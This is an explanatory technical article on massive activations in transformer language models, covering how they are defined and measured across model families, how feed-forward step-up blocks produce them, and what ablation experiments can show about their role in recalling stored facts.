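# Massive Activations in Large Language Models and the Recall of Stored Facts

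## What happens inside a language model when it reads a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They then keep the weights fixed. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. Most transformers produce massive activations as they process text. These are a few internal numbers that are thousands of times larger than the numbers around them. One open question is whether they help a model recall the facts it learned in training, and the answer depends on a few parts of the transformer.

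The short prompt "The city of Krasnodar is in" is enough to show those parts at work. Its wording follows a template from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which paired cities of more than half a million people with true and false countries. A model that has learned where Krasnodar is should continue with "Russia".

### From words to a hidden state

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "city" is usually one token, while a rarer name like "Krasnodar" tends to break into several. Many models also add a special start token at the beginning. The six words of the prompt then become about ten tokens.

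The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which is part of its weights, and gets a list of numbers. This list is the first version of the token's hidden state, the vector that the model keeps for that token and revises as it works. Many researchers call this the "residual stream." Each coordinate of the vector is a channel. The Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 4,096 channels, so a ten-token prompt gives about 40,000 numbers at each of its 32 layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "activation" to mean a single one of these numbers, the value in one channel at one token. The model computes its activations afresh for each prompt, while its weights stay the same.

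Every layer consists of two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Both follow the same rule. The block takes a normalised copy of the hidden state, computes something from it, and adds the result to the original:

h_new = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state before the block and F is what the block computes. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show that when this rule repeats, the hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. The rule has no step that erases. Suppose an early block adds 2,000 to one channel at one token, and each of the next sixty blocks adds between −1 and 1 to the same channel at that token. The number will still be between 1,940 and 2,060 at the end. To remove it, a later block would have to add roughly −2,000 to that channel. Ordinary information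 survives for the same reason, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the hidden state to a communication channel that later layers read from and add to.

The normalisation matters more than it may seem to. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i × h_i / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h_1² + h_2² + … + h_d²) / d)

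The letter d stands for the number of channels, and g_i is a gain that the model learns for channel i. Doubling every number in h also doubles RMS(h), so the output stays the same. The block receives the direction of the hidden state and learns nothing about its length. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector first.)

When one entry of a vector is huge, this normalisation shrinks all the others. If 4,096 channels all hold 0.2 and the gains are 1, the root mean square is 0.2 and every channel reaches the block as 1. If one channel instead holds 2,000, the root mean square rises to about 31, the large channel reaches the block as 64, and each of the others reaches it as about 0.006. The large value therefore dominates the block's input at that token. The other 4,095 values in the hidden state are still 0.2, because the block normalised only a copy.

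### Attention and feed-forward blocks

Attention blocks move information from one token to another. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's normalised hidden state by its own three weight matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. A large entry in a query or key is different from a large entry in the hidden state, even though the head computes queries and keys from the hidden state.

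Take the last token, "in". The head multiplies the query of "in" with the key of each token in the prompt, which gives one score per token, and divides the scores by the square root of the key's length. It then turns the scores s_1 to s_n into weights by means of the softmax function:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. The block combines the sums from all its heads and adds the result to the hidden state of "in". If the query at "in" matches the key at the last piece of "Krasnodar", the head copies information about the city to "in", where the model has to produce a country.

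A causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. Only the last token can attend to the whole prompt, so the model makes its prediction from that position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same whatever text follows.

Softmax also makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, because it divides each exponential, which is always positive, by the sum of them all. A head therefore cannot lower its total attention when no token in the prompt holds relevant information. Giving every token a low score doesn't change this, because only the differences between scores affect the weights. For example, ten scores of −10 give the same weights as ten scores of 0, a tenth each. To add almost nothing, the head must put nearly all the weight on a token whose value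 vector is close to zero.

Feed-forward blocks handle each token separately. In the basic version, a first weight matrix compares the normalised hidden state with thousands of patterns, and a non-linear function turns each match into a strength. A second matrix holds one output vector per pattern. The block multiplies each output vector by the strength of its match and adds the sum of the results to the hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this step as a memory lookup, with the patterns as keys and the output vectors as values. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) On this reading, a feed-forward block is a natural place to look for a stored fact, because a pattern that responds to "Krasnodar" could bring up a vector that favours "Russia".

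After the last block, the model normalises the hidden state of "in" once more and multiplies it by a final matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Recalling a fact, using the prompt, reciting a text

If a model is asked which country Krasnodar is in and answers "Russia", the answer came from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) call this parametric knowledge in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, and give the capital of the United States as an example. Contextual knowledge is information the model can get only from its prompt. One of their tests hides a passkey in meaningless text and then asks for it. The model can't have learned the passkey in training, so a correct answer must come from the prompt.

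Factual recall means producing a stored fact that the prompt does not contain. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Krasnodar, "is in" and Russia. They give the model the first two and check whether it generates the third. This tests association, which requires somewhat less than knowing what is true. For example, Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-2-70B still ranked France as the most probable country after the words "The city of Paris is not in".

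Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a stretch of training text word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it with passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first 50 tokens, computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. That is a high probability for a passage this long, because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had not memorised most books by this measure. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced a near-perfect copy of the book when given only the opening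 words of the first chapter.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, take such extraction as evidence that the weights encode the text in some form, though one quite unlike a database. A memorised page resembles a fact about Krasnodar in that respect, but the page is one fixed sequence of tokens, whereas a model can give the fact in answer to many different wordings. The two may well rely on different mechanisms, so a finding about recitation need not hold for factual recall.

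### What an ablation can prove

To find out what a part of a model does, researchers often remove it or overwrite its output and see which abilities suffer. This is called ablation, and the result depends on what replaces the part's output. The simplest choice is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to treat it as a component's neutral state. If a channel holds 2,000 on every prompt, setting it to zero is a large change. Ferrando and colleagues make the related point that zeros and random noise can push a model into states it never enters in normal use. Researchers can instead use the part's average over many inputs, or its value on a different prompt. Using the average is a milder change, and it tests only whether the value's variation from prompt to prompt matters.

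Researchers usually measure general damage to a model with perplexity, which shows how badly the model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Sun, Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for LLaMA2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This uncertainty is about the same as that of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens at every step.

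If researchers ablate part of a model and it no longer answers "Russia", they have shown that the model needed that part, but not that the part held the fact. A study of a computer chip shows why. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time, checking each time whether three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred more were necessary for some games but not the rest. A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong is still not a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the game is a program that the processor reads from memory.

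If a part of a language model is necessary for nearly every computation, removing, or ablating, it will eliminate the recall of facts along with grammar and arithmetic, so a loss of recall means little until one knows what else was lost. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports an ablation that raised perplexity enormously, so the specific loss it measured might partly reflect general corruption. It proposes removing the part gradually and comparing the result with other removals that do equal damage overall. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and treats an ablation as a stress test of the model that does not reveal the part's normal function. Even when recall survives an ablation, the part may still have been contributing, since Ferrando and colleagues note that later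 components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by corrupting the prompt, copying an internal value from an intact run into the corrupted one, and checking whether the right answer returns. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas putting a corrupted value into an intact run tests whether the original value is necessary.

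Even if restoring a layer's output is enough to recover a fact, that doesn't show the fact is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt about the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the name cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at a time showed which layers brought the answer back. For 652 facts in the model GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between how well restoring a layer recovered the answer and how well editing its weights changed the fact. At one layer the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and the editing method could rewrite facts at nearly every layer they tried. So a layer can carry a fact towards the answer without being the best place, or the only place, to change it. *From Approximation to Emergence*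 (2026) accordingly calls for several kinds of evidence together: removal destroys the behaviour, restoration brings it back, a simpler substitute preserves it, and the effect holds on fresh examples.

A hidden state lasts only as long as the prompt, so the weights must store lasting facts, such as which country Krasnodar is in. The few enormous numbers in the hidden state could still matter when the model retrieves such a fact. They might carry information specific to Krasnodar, or the model might need them to work at all, in which case recall would fail without them along with everything else. The question is whether they have a role in recalling facts and, if so, which of these two it is.

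## What are massive activations, and where do they appear?

Most of the numbers in a language model's hidden states are small. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, half are below about 0.2 in magnitude, but a few are in the thousands. Sun and colleagues named these large numbers massive activations in 2024, and researchers still use their definition, which they described as loose. A massive activation is a single number in the hidden state whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and channels at that layer.

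For a ten-token prompt, at most four of LLaMA2-7B's roughly 40,000 activations at each layer are massive. In one example, the four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The fifth-largest was 157, which is above 100 but doesn't qualify because it is only about 785 times the median.

### The first measurements

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in models from several developers. Three of their examples show how much the details vary:

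| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

Within a model, massive activations appear in the same channels whatever the text. Mixtral and Mistral-7B, an earlier model from the same developer, both have them in channel 2070, which suggested to Sun and colleagues that the developer had built Mixtral from Mistral-7B.

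The values hardly change between inputs either. Over 100 long sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5%. The second largest averaged −1,507 and varied by a similar proportion. Ordinary activations vary far more relative to their size. At a position of median magnitude, the mean was 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3.

In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink sharply. The rise comes at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B, whose massive activations can exceed 15,000. The nearly constant values are natural in a network whose blocks can only add to the hidden state. The abrupt rise is more surprising, since it means that a single layer produces the massive activations, rather than many layers each adding a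 little.

A spike token is a token whose hidden state contains massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token is a spike token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break is one too. Other models, including LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, also have massive activations at other punctuation marks and at words that mean little by themselves, such as "from" and "of". In LLaMA2-70B, they also appear at the digit "2" in some dates.

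The prompt "The city of Krasnodar is in" contains no full stop or line break, so LLaMA2-7B should have just two massive activations on it, both at the first token. There should be none at the pieces of "Krasnodar" or at "in", where the model has to name a country. The two values would be the same if the prompt asked about Paris, because the city's name comes after the first token. In Mixtral, "of" might also be a spike token, but it too comes before the city's name.

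Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests without the special token that marks the start of a text in many models. When they added it, the massive activations in the two smaller LLaMA2 models stayed at the same positions, but some of Mixtral's moved to the start token. Further training for chat barely changed the values or positions, except that Mixtral no longer had massive activations at line breaks.

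### Earlier sightings

Other researchers had come across massive activations before they had that name. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined why the hidden states of any two randomly chosen words in GPT-2's last layer have very high cosine similarity, which compares two vectors by the angle between them. They calculated each channel's contribution to the similarity and found that one to five channels, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated it. In GPT-2's second-to-last layer, three of the 768 channels accounted for about 80% of the similarity, and Sun and colleagues note that such channels contained values of up to 3,000. The rogue dimensions also correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, as one would expect if spike tokens were partly responsible.

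BERT is an older transformer that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) significantly disrupted its performance by disabling a few dimensions of its layer outputs, which changed less than 0.0001% of its weights. They attributed this to normalisation weights that were unusually large in the same dimension throughout the model. They found the same pattern in six models of the BERT family and in four others, including GPT-2, although disabling the dimensions harmed some models more than others. By 2023, researchers had also noticed that the hidden state of GPT-2's first token grows in length much faster than those of the other tokens.

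Only some of these observations are examples of massive activations. In the last layer of XLNet, which Timkey and van Schijndel also examined, one channel averaged 180 over a large sample of tokens, while the other channels averaged close to zero. A channel with such a high average probably has large values at most tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single number at a single token.

### Outlier features, massive values and large weights

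An outlier feature is a channel that is moderately large at many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues described these channels in 2022 because they cause problems when engineers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Their definition requires a channel's magnitude to exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues applied this definition to 100 sequences, required a channel to meet it in more than 90 of them, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these channels had massive activations.

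LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two tokens of a 4,096-token sequence, or 0.05%, which is too few to make a channel an outlier feature. The test does show that channels 1415 and 2533 have ordinary values at nearly all other tokens. But Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that certain channels of GPT2-Medium are unusually large at every token and largest at the first. In that model, a channel can be an outlier feature and also contain a massive activation.

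Massive values are different from massive activations. Jin and colleagues, who study how models use facts from the prompt, use the term for unusually large values in some dimensions of an attention head's query and key vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, each of these vectors has 128 dimensions, while the hidden state, where massive activations appear, has 4,096 channels. A massive value in dimension 50 of a head has no particular connection to channel 50 of the hidden state.

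A huge number in the hidden state does not seem to produce huge numbers in the query and key. Sun and colleagues followed the two spike tokens of a short text through the attention block of layer 3 in LLaMA2-7B. After normalisation, each token's vector was close to zero except in two channels, but the queries, keys and values computed from it had no comparable extremes. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B-Chat had by far the longest hidden-state vectors, but much shorter key and value vectors than other tokens. Damaging the massive values in queries and keys is therefore a different experiment from removing massive activations, and its results need not apply to massive activations.

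Large weights are also different from massive activations, because they are part of the model and exist before it processes any prompt. The two can still be related. In LLaMA2-13B, for example, one unusually large normalisation weight belongs to channel 2100, which also contains massive activations.

| Term | What is large | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | One number, above 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more | Hidden state, in one channel at one token |
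| Outlier feature | One channel, moderately large at many tokens | Hidden state |
| Massive value | One dimension of the queries or keys | Inside an attention head |
| Large weight | One of the model's fixed parameters | In the model itself, the same for every prompt |

### Massive activations in newer models

Most recent models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. By their count, 20 met the 2024 definition. The largest activation in each model ranged from 122 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Google's Gemma3-27B-it.

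In most model families, larger models have larger peaks, but models of similar size can differ greatly. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has nearly as many weights but uses only a small part of them for each token, reached 1,512. Longer training also seems to raise the peak a little. In Ling-mini, it grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Qwen2.5-1.5B and three versions of Qwen3.5 (0.8B, 9B and 35B-A3B) failed the test. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, had already found that OLMo-2-7B lacks massive activations, although its predecessor OLMo-7B has them. They also tested models with and without the start token, and found that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with it. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how a researcher prepares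 the text.

Owen and colleagues found other differences from the LLaMA2 pattern. In Gemma-3 and Falcon-7B, some massive activations appeared at words with a clear meaning, such as "polished" and "cold". This matters for factual recall because a city name, which is also a meaningful word, may be a spike token in some models. In Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma-3 models, the largest value kept rising from layer to layer instead of levelling off. They suspect this is because these models normalise the output of each block as well as its input. In all the models they studied, however, massive activations were still few and confined to a small number of fixed channels.

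### Peaks in hybrid models

The low values in Qwen3.5 may come from its hybrid design, which repeats a pattern of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer. Full attention is the ordinary kind, in which each token can draw on every earlier token separately, and its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size.

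Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied 12 public hybrid models, which mix linear-attention and full-attention layers, and many smaller ones. In each text they tracked the main attention sink, the token that receives the most attention although it usually carries little relevant information. This is usually the first token. Its largest activation rose just before each full-attention layer and fell afterwards. In small hybrids where one layer in twelve used full attention, the last linear layer before a full-attention layer had the highest value of the linear layers leading up to it in at least 99.4% of cases. They also trained models with a single full-attention layer at layer 4, 12 or 20, and the peak moved with that layer, although it was weak at layer 4.

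In one peak that was traced in detail, layer 11 added a large number to one channel, and layer 12, which used full attention, added a number of the opposite sign that cancelled most of it. So a network can remove most of a massive activation if it has the weights to do so.

When more of the layers use full attention, the peaks begin to merge. In one hybrid with 1.3 billion weights, the values between peaks averaged 18% of the lower neighbouring peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one layer in three did. The plateau in LLaMA2-7B looks like the end of this progression, since all of its layers use full attention.

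Qwen3.5 also multiplies the output of its full-attention layers by gates, learned factors that can reduce it. When Su and colleagues added such gates to a small hybrid model, the peaks became much smaller but stayed in the same places. The gates probably explain part of the difference between Qwen3.5 and older models, although Qwen3.5's training may also have contributed. In the four Qwen3.5 models that Su and colleagues measured, the largest activation at the sink averaged 14 to 24 between the peaks. This is well below the threshold of 100, but about four to twelve times the corresponding figure at ordinary tokens.

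### Spike tokens that appear late

Models that write out long chains of reasoning can develop additional spike tokens partway through the network. Wong and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B problems from a mathematics competition. The first three tokens of the text had unusually long hidden states from the early layers on, as in older models. But tokens 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one text had hidden states of ordinary length until layer 22, where a feed-forward block made them many times longer. Wong and colleagues call such tokens secondary sinks because they also attract attention, though less than the first token does. Secondary sinks last for 2 to 22 layers.

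Wong and colleagues identified secondary sinks by looking for hidden states with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the first token's hidden state. They did not apply the 2024 thresholds. But a few channels dominate the first token's hidden state, so another hidden state that points in almost the same direction and is much longer than usual very likely has massive activations in the same channels.

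Secondary sinks appeared in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and in the reasoning model QwQ, but not in CodeLlama or several other families. They were weak or absent in small base models and more prominent in versions with extra training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues suggest that the sinks support reasoning, but the evidence so far is only a correlation. How the sinks affect what a model writes is still unknown.

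Secondary sinks can appear anywhere in a text, including after the name of a city or a person, though most are at tokens with little meaning. Massive activations at a sink that follows a name could therefore depend on that name, unlike those at the first token.

### Does the 2024 definition still fit?

The definition still identifies massive activations in most models, but borderline cases depend on how one calculates the median. Sun and colleagues used all the tokens at a layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used only the token that contains the peak. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968 and a median of 13.9 at that token, a ratio of about 574, so it fails by the second method. But Chen and colleagues also report that 90% of the values at that layer are below 1.37. The median for the whole layer must therefore be below 1.37 too, which makes the peak more than 5,800 times as large, so the model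 appears to pass easily by Sun and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues also seem to have applied their own method inconsistently, since they count Gemma-2-2B as passing although the peak they list for it is only about 59 times the median at its token.

Using a single token makes sense because a model normalises each token's vector separately. But nothing special happens at a ratio of 1,000. If one channel out of 4,096 is 574 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for 98.8% of the vector's squared length, compared with 99.6% at a ratio of 1,000. In both cases, one number almost completely determines what the next block receives. The threshold of 100 is even less relevant to how the network works, since normalisation removes the vector's overall scale. A model that fails the 2024 definition may therefore still have a few numbers that dominate the hidden states of certain tokens.

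## How does a network produce a massive activation?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the abrupt rise at layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B to that layer's feed-forward block, which they call a step-up block. The first token's hidden state has values of ordinary size when it enters this block, and the block's output contains a few enormous ones. Later blocks barely change these massive activations, because a typical middle block adds values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels.

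Near the end of the network, one or more step-down blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign, which brings the hidden state back to its usual range. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second-to-last layer. In Qwen3-14B, the step-up block is the feed-forward block of layer 7, and the step-down block is the attention block of layer 40, the last layer. Qwen2.5-14B uses four step-down blocks. This step is probably necessary because the model also has to predict what follows a spike token. If the massive activations remained, the final normalisation would make the hidden states of all spike tokens almost the same.

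*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) attributes the sudden drop to a layer's negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it. If the factor is negative, the output points the opposite way, so adding it to the hidden state makes the hidden state smaller.

### An amplifier that squares its input

Llama-style models use a gated version of the feed-forward block. Each of its thousands of intermediate units has two weight vectors, a "gate" vector g_i and an "up" vector u_i. If x is the normalised hidden state of a token, unit i computes

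z_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x), where SiLU(a) = a / (1 + exp(−a))

A "down" matrix D, with one weight for each pair of channel and unit, then gives the block's output in channel k:

y_k = D_k1 z_1 + D_k2 z_2 + … + D_km z_m

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero. For spike tokens in the step-up block of LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the vector of gate values. One can therefore leave it out as an approximation. Each z_i is then the product of g_i · x and u_i · x, and the output in channel k is a weighted sum of such products:

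y_k ≈ xᵀ S_k x

S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the model's weights. The expression is a quadratic form in x, so doubling x quadruples it.

Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions s_j, each with an eigenvalue λ_j, and the quadratic form equals the sum of λ_j (s_j · x)² over all j. In most channels of LLaMA2-7B, no eigenvalue is much larger than the others. But in the channels where massive activations appear, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so only its term matters. These channels also share nearly the same leading direction, s, although each has its own λ.

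RMSNorm gives every x the same length, √d, if one counts its learned gains as part of the weight matrices that follow. With 4,096 channels the length is 64. Since s has length 1, s · x is 64 times the cosine of the angle between them, and so

y_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k × d × cos²(s, x)

(The published derivation ends with √d times the plain cosine, which must be a misprint, since it loses the square from the line before.)

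Suppose that λ is 2.5 in one channel and −1.5 in another. A token whose x has a cosine of 0.5 with s produces an output of 4,096 × 0.25 = 1,024 times λ, or 2,560 in the first channel and −1,536 in the second. A token with a cosine of 0.02 produces only about 1.6 times λ, or 4.1 and −2.5. A cosine of 0.02 is roughly what to expect from a token unrelated to s, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. The first token's output is 625 times larger than the second's because its cosine is 25 times larger and the output grows with the square of the cosine.

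This explains several regularities in massive activations. They appear in the same few channels because only those channels have such a large eigenvalue. They appear together because the channels share a direction, and they keep the same ratio to each other because that ratio depends only on the eigenvalues. Their signs are fixed because the squared cosine can't be negative.

All the massive activations that a step-up block creates at a token depend on a single number, the cosine, so they can carry very little information about which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the hidden states of different spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B and found that they varied before the step-up block but pointed in almost the same direction after it. The ordinary channels can still hold information about the token, but they contribute very little to the vector's length.

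A network can produce massive activations without squaring, although squaring explains why the jump is so sudden. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing only the feed-forward block. Activations peaked at 3,818 with the gated design. They still reached 3,369 with an older design that has no gate and so doesn't multiply two copies of its input. Replacing each block with a single linear layer lowered the peak to 688, and replacing it with more attention lowered it to 637. In those two models, the large values built up gradually over many layers.

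### Why the first token sets it off

A token becomes a spike token if its normalised hidden state lines up with s when it reaches the step-up block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested nearly every item in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items became spike tokens, and the share was above 98% in every model. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

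So if a prompt without a start token began with "Krasnodar", the first piece of the name would almost certainly be a spike token.

Unlike later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives it an attention weight of 1 and outputs the token's own value vector, so the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix that multiplies x. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this matrix turns nearly any token towards s. At later positions, each head mixes in value vectors from other tokens, and the result usually points in a different direction.

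Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by intervening in five models. They first checked another possible cause, rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. When they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, the token attracted about as much attention as before in four models and rather more in Mistral-7B. They didn't alter the queries, so this is evidence only against the rotation of the first token's key as the cause.

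They then forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. Its hidden state grew much longer than those of its neighbours, as the first token's does, and later tokens began to attend to it. This happened in all five models, though only weakly in Mistral-7B. Restricting the token's attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect on attention, while restricting it in three middle or three late layers produced almost none. This fits the idea that the token has to line up with s before an early step-up block.

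Kiya and colleagues think the unmixed value vector, rather than the attention pattern itself, causes massive activations. One reason is that a prompt that repeats one word can also produce them, even though its tokens attend to one another.

### Full stops, line breaks and start tokens

Full stops and line breaks seem to get a similar result by attending mostly to themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of these delimiters point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's gains, so normalisation makes them unusually long. In many early heads, a delimiter then gives most of its attention to itself, whatever text precedes it. Its value vector mixes little with those of other tokens, and the early layers turn it towards s.

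There is less evidence for this than for the account of the first token. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether unmixed value vectors explain spike tokens that occur naturally in the middle of a text, and Wang et al. report that first tokens and later tokens reach their large hidden states through different computations. It is also unclear why LLaMA2-7B produces massive activations at the first full stop or line break but not at later ones, which have the same embeddings.

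In some models, the start token also triggers massive activations. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) moved it around in a short text and found that, in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it had massive activations wherever they placed it. Without a start token, Mistral-7B had massive activations at the first full stop but not at the first word, so being first is not always enough to trigger them.

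Results for LLaMA2-7B conflict. Oh and colleagues saw no massive activations when they placed the start token after the first full stop, but Kiya and colleagues saw them when they moved it to position 16. Kiya and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they tested 100 Wikipedia passages, while Oh and colleagues tested a single example, though a full stop before the start token may affect the result.

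### How much does normalisation contribute?

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the feed-forward block is the main driver of massive activations, while the normalisation before it controls the scale. In Qwen3-4B, they found that massive activations begin at layer 7. In earlier layers, the normalised vectors that enter the feed-forward block are of similar length for the first token and for the others. At layer 7, the first token's vector is much longer, and an unusually large part of its squared length lies in channels where RMSNorm has large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it far more.

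This is compatible with the quadratic account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the gains as part of the feed-forward weights, so the extra length shows up in λ and s instead of in x. Shi and colleagues keep the gains separate, so the contribution of the gains is visible. That contribution can be large because the gain is squared, so a gain of 3 in the channel that matters makes the output nine times as large.

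### A single gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, argue that one channel of the step-up block's input controls whether massive activations appear. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B random sequences of five tokens. In one sequence, the first token was the Czech word "stejně", and its normalised vector had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894 and had no massive activations.

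The trigger appears in channel 894, a different channel from those with the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the gating channel is 310, but the massive activations are in channels 1415 and 2533.

Mao and colleagues then fed the step-up block random numbers. The output contained massive activations when they put the largest number in channel 894, but not when they put it in channel 0 or 1742. They found a gating channel in each of the five other models they examined, including QwQ-32B. In three of the six models, the trigger is a large negative value instead of a large positive one.

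They also derived the squaring another way. If one entry of x, t, is far larger than all the others, then g_i · x and u_i · x are each roughly t times a fixed weight. SiLU shuts off the units whose gate value is negative and leaves the rest almost unchanged, so the output grows with t². For channel 894, nearly all of this growth comes from a single intermediate unit, number 1417. This unit's column of the down matrix has large weights for only a few channels, and the block's output has the same pattern.

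This derivation doesn't require SiLU to leave the whole vector of gate values unchanged, and SiLU often changes it substantially. Mao and colleagues compared the vector before and after SiLU for first tokens and found a cosine similarity of 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, 0.86 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They conclude that the assumption behind the first derivation holds approximately in just one of their six models. The output can still grow with the square of the input when that assumption fails, because SiLU has to leave only the few units that matter unchanged, even if it shuts off thousands of others.

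But setting channel 894 to zero hardly changes how much attention the first token receives. Mao and colleagues overwrote the channel's value for the first token of ten sentences and measured the attention that token received in the next layer. With the original value of about 8.8, it received 89%. The share hardly changed for any value down to −2.5, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. If the channel acted alone, zero should have been enough to stop the effect. Other channels probably also push the token towards s, so that only a strongly negative value in channel 894 outweighs them. Attention is also an imperfect measure here, because normalisation can make the next layer's input almost the same even when the massive activation is much smaller.

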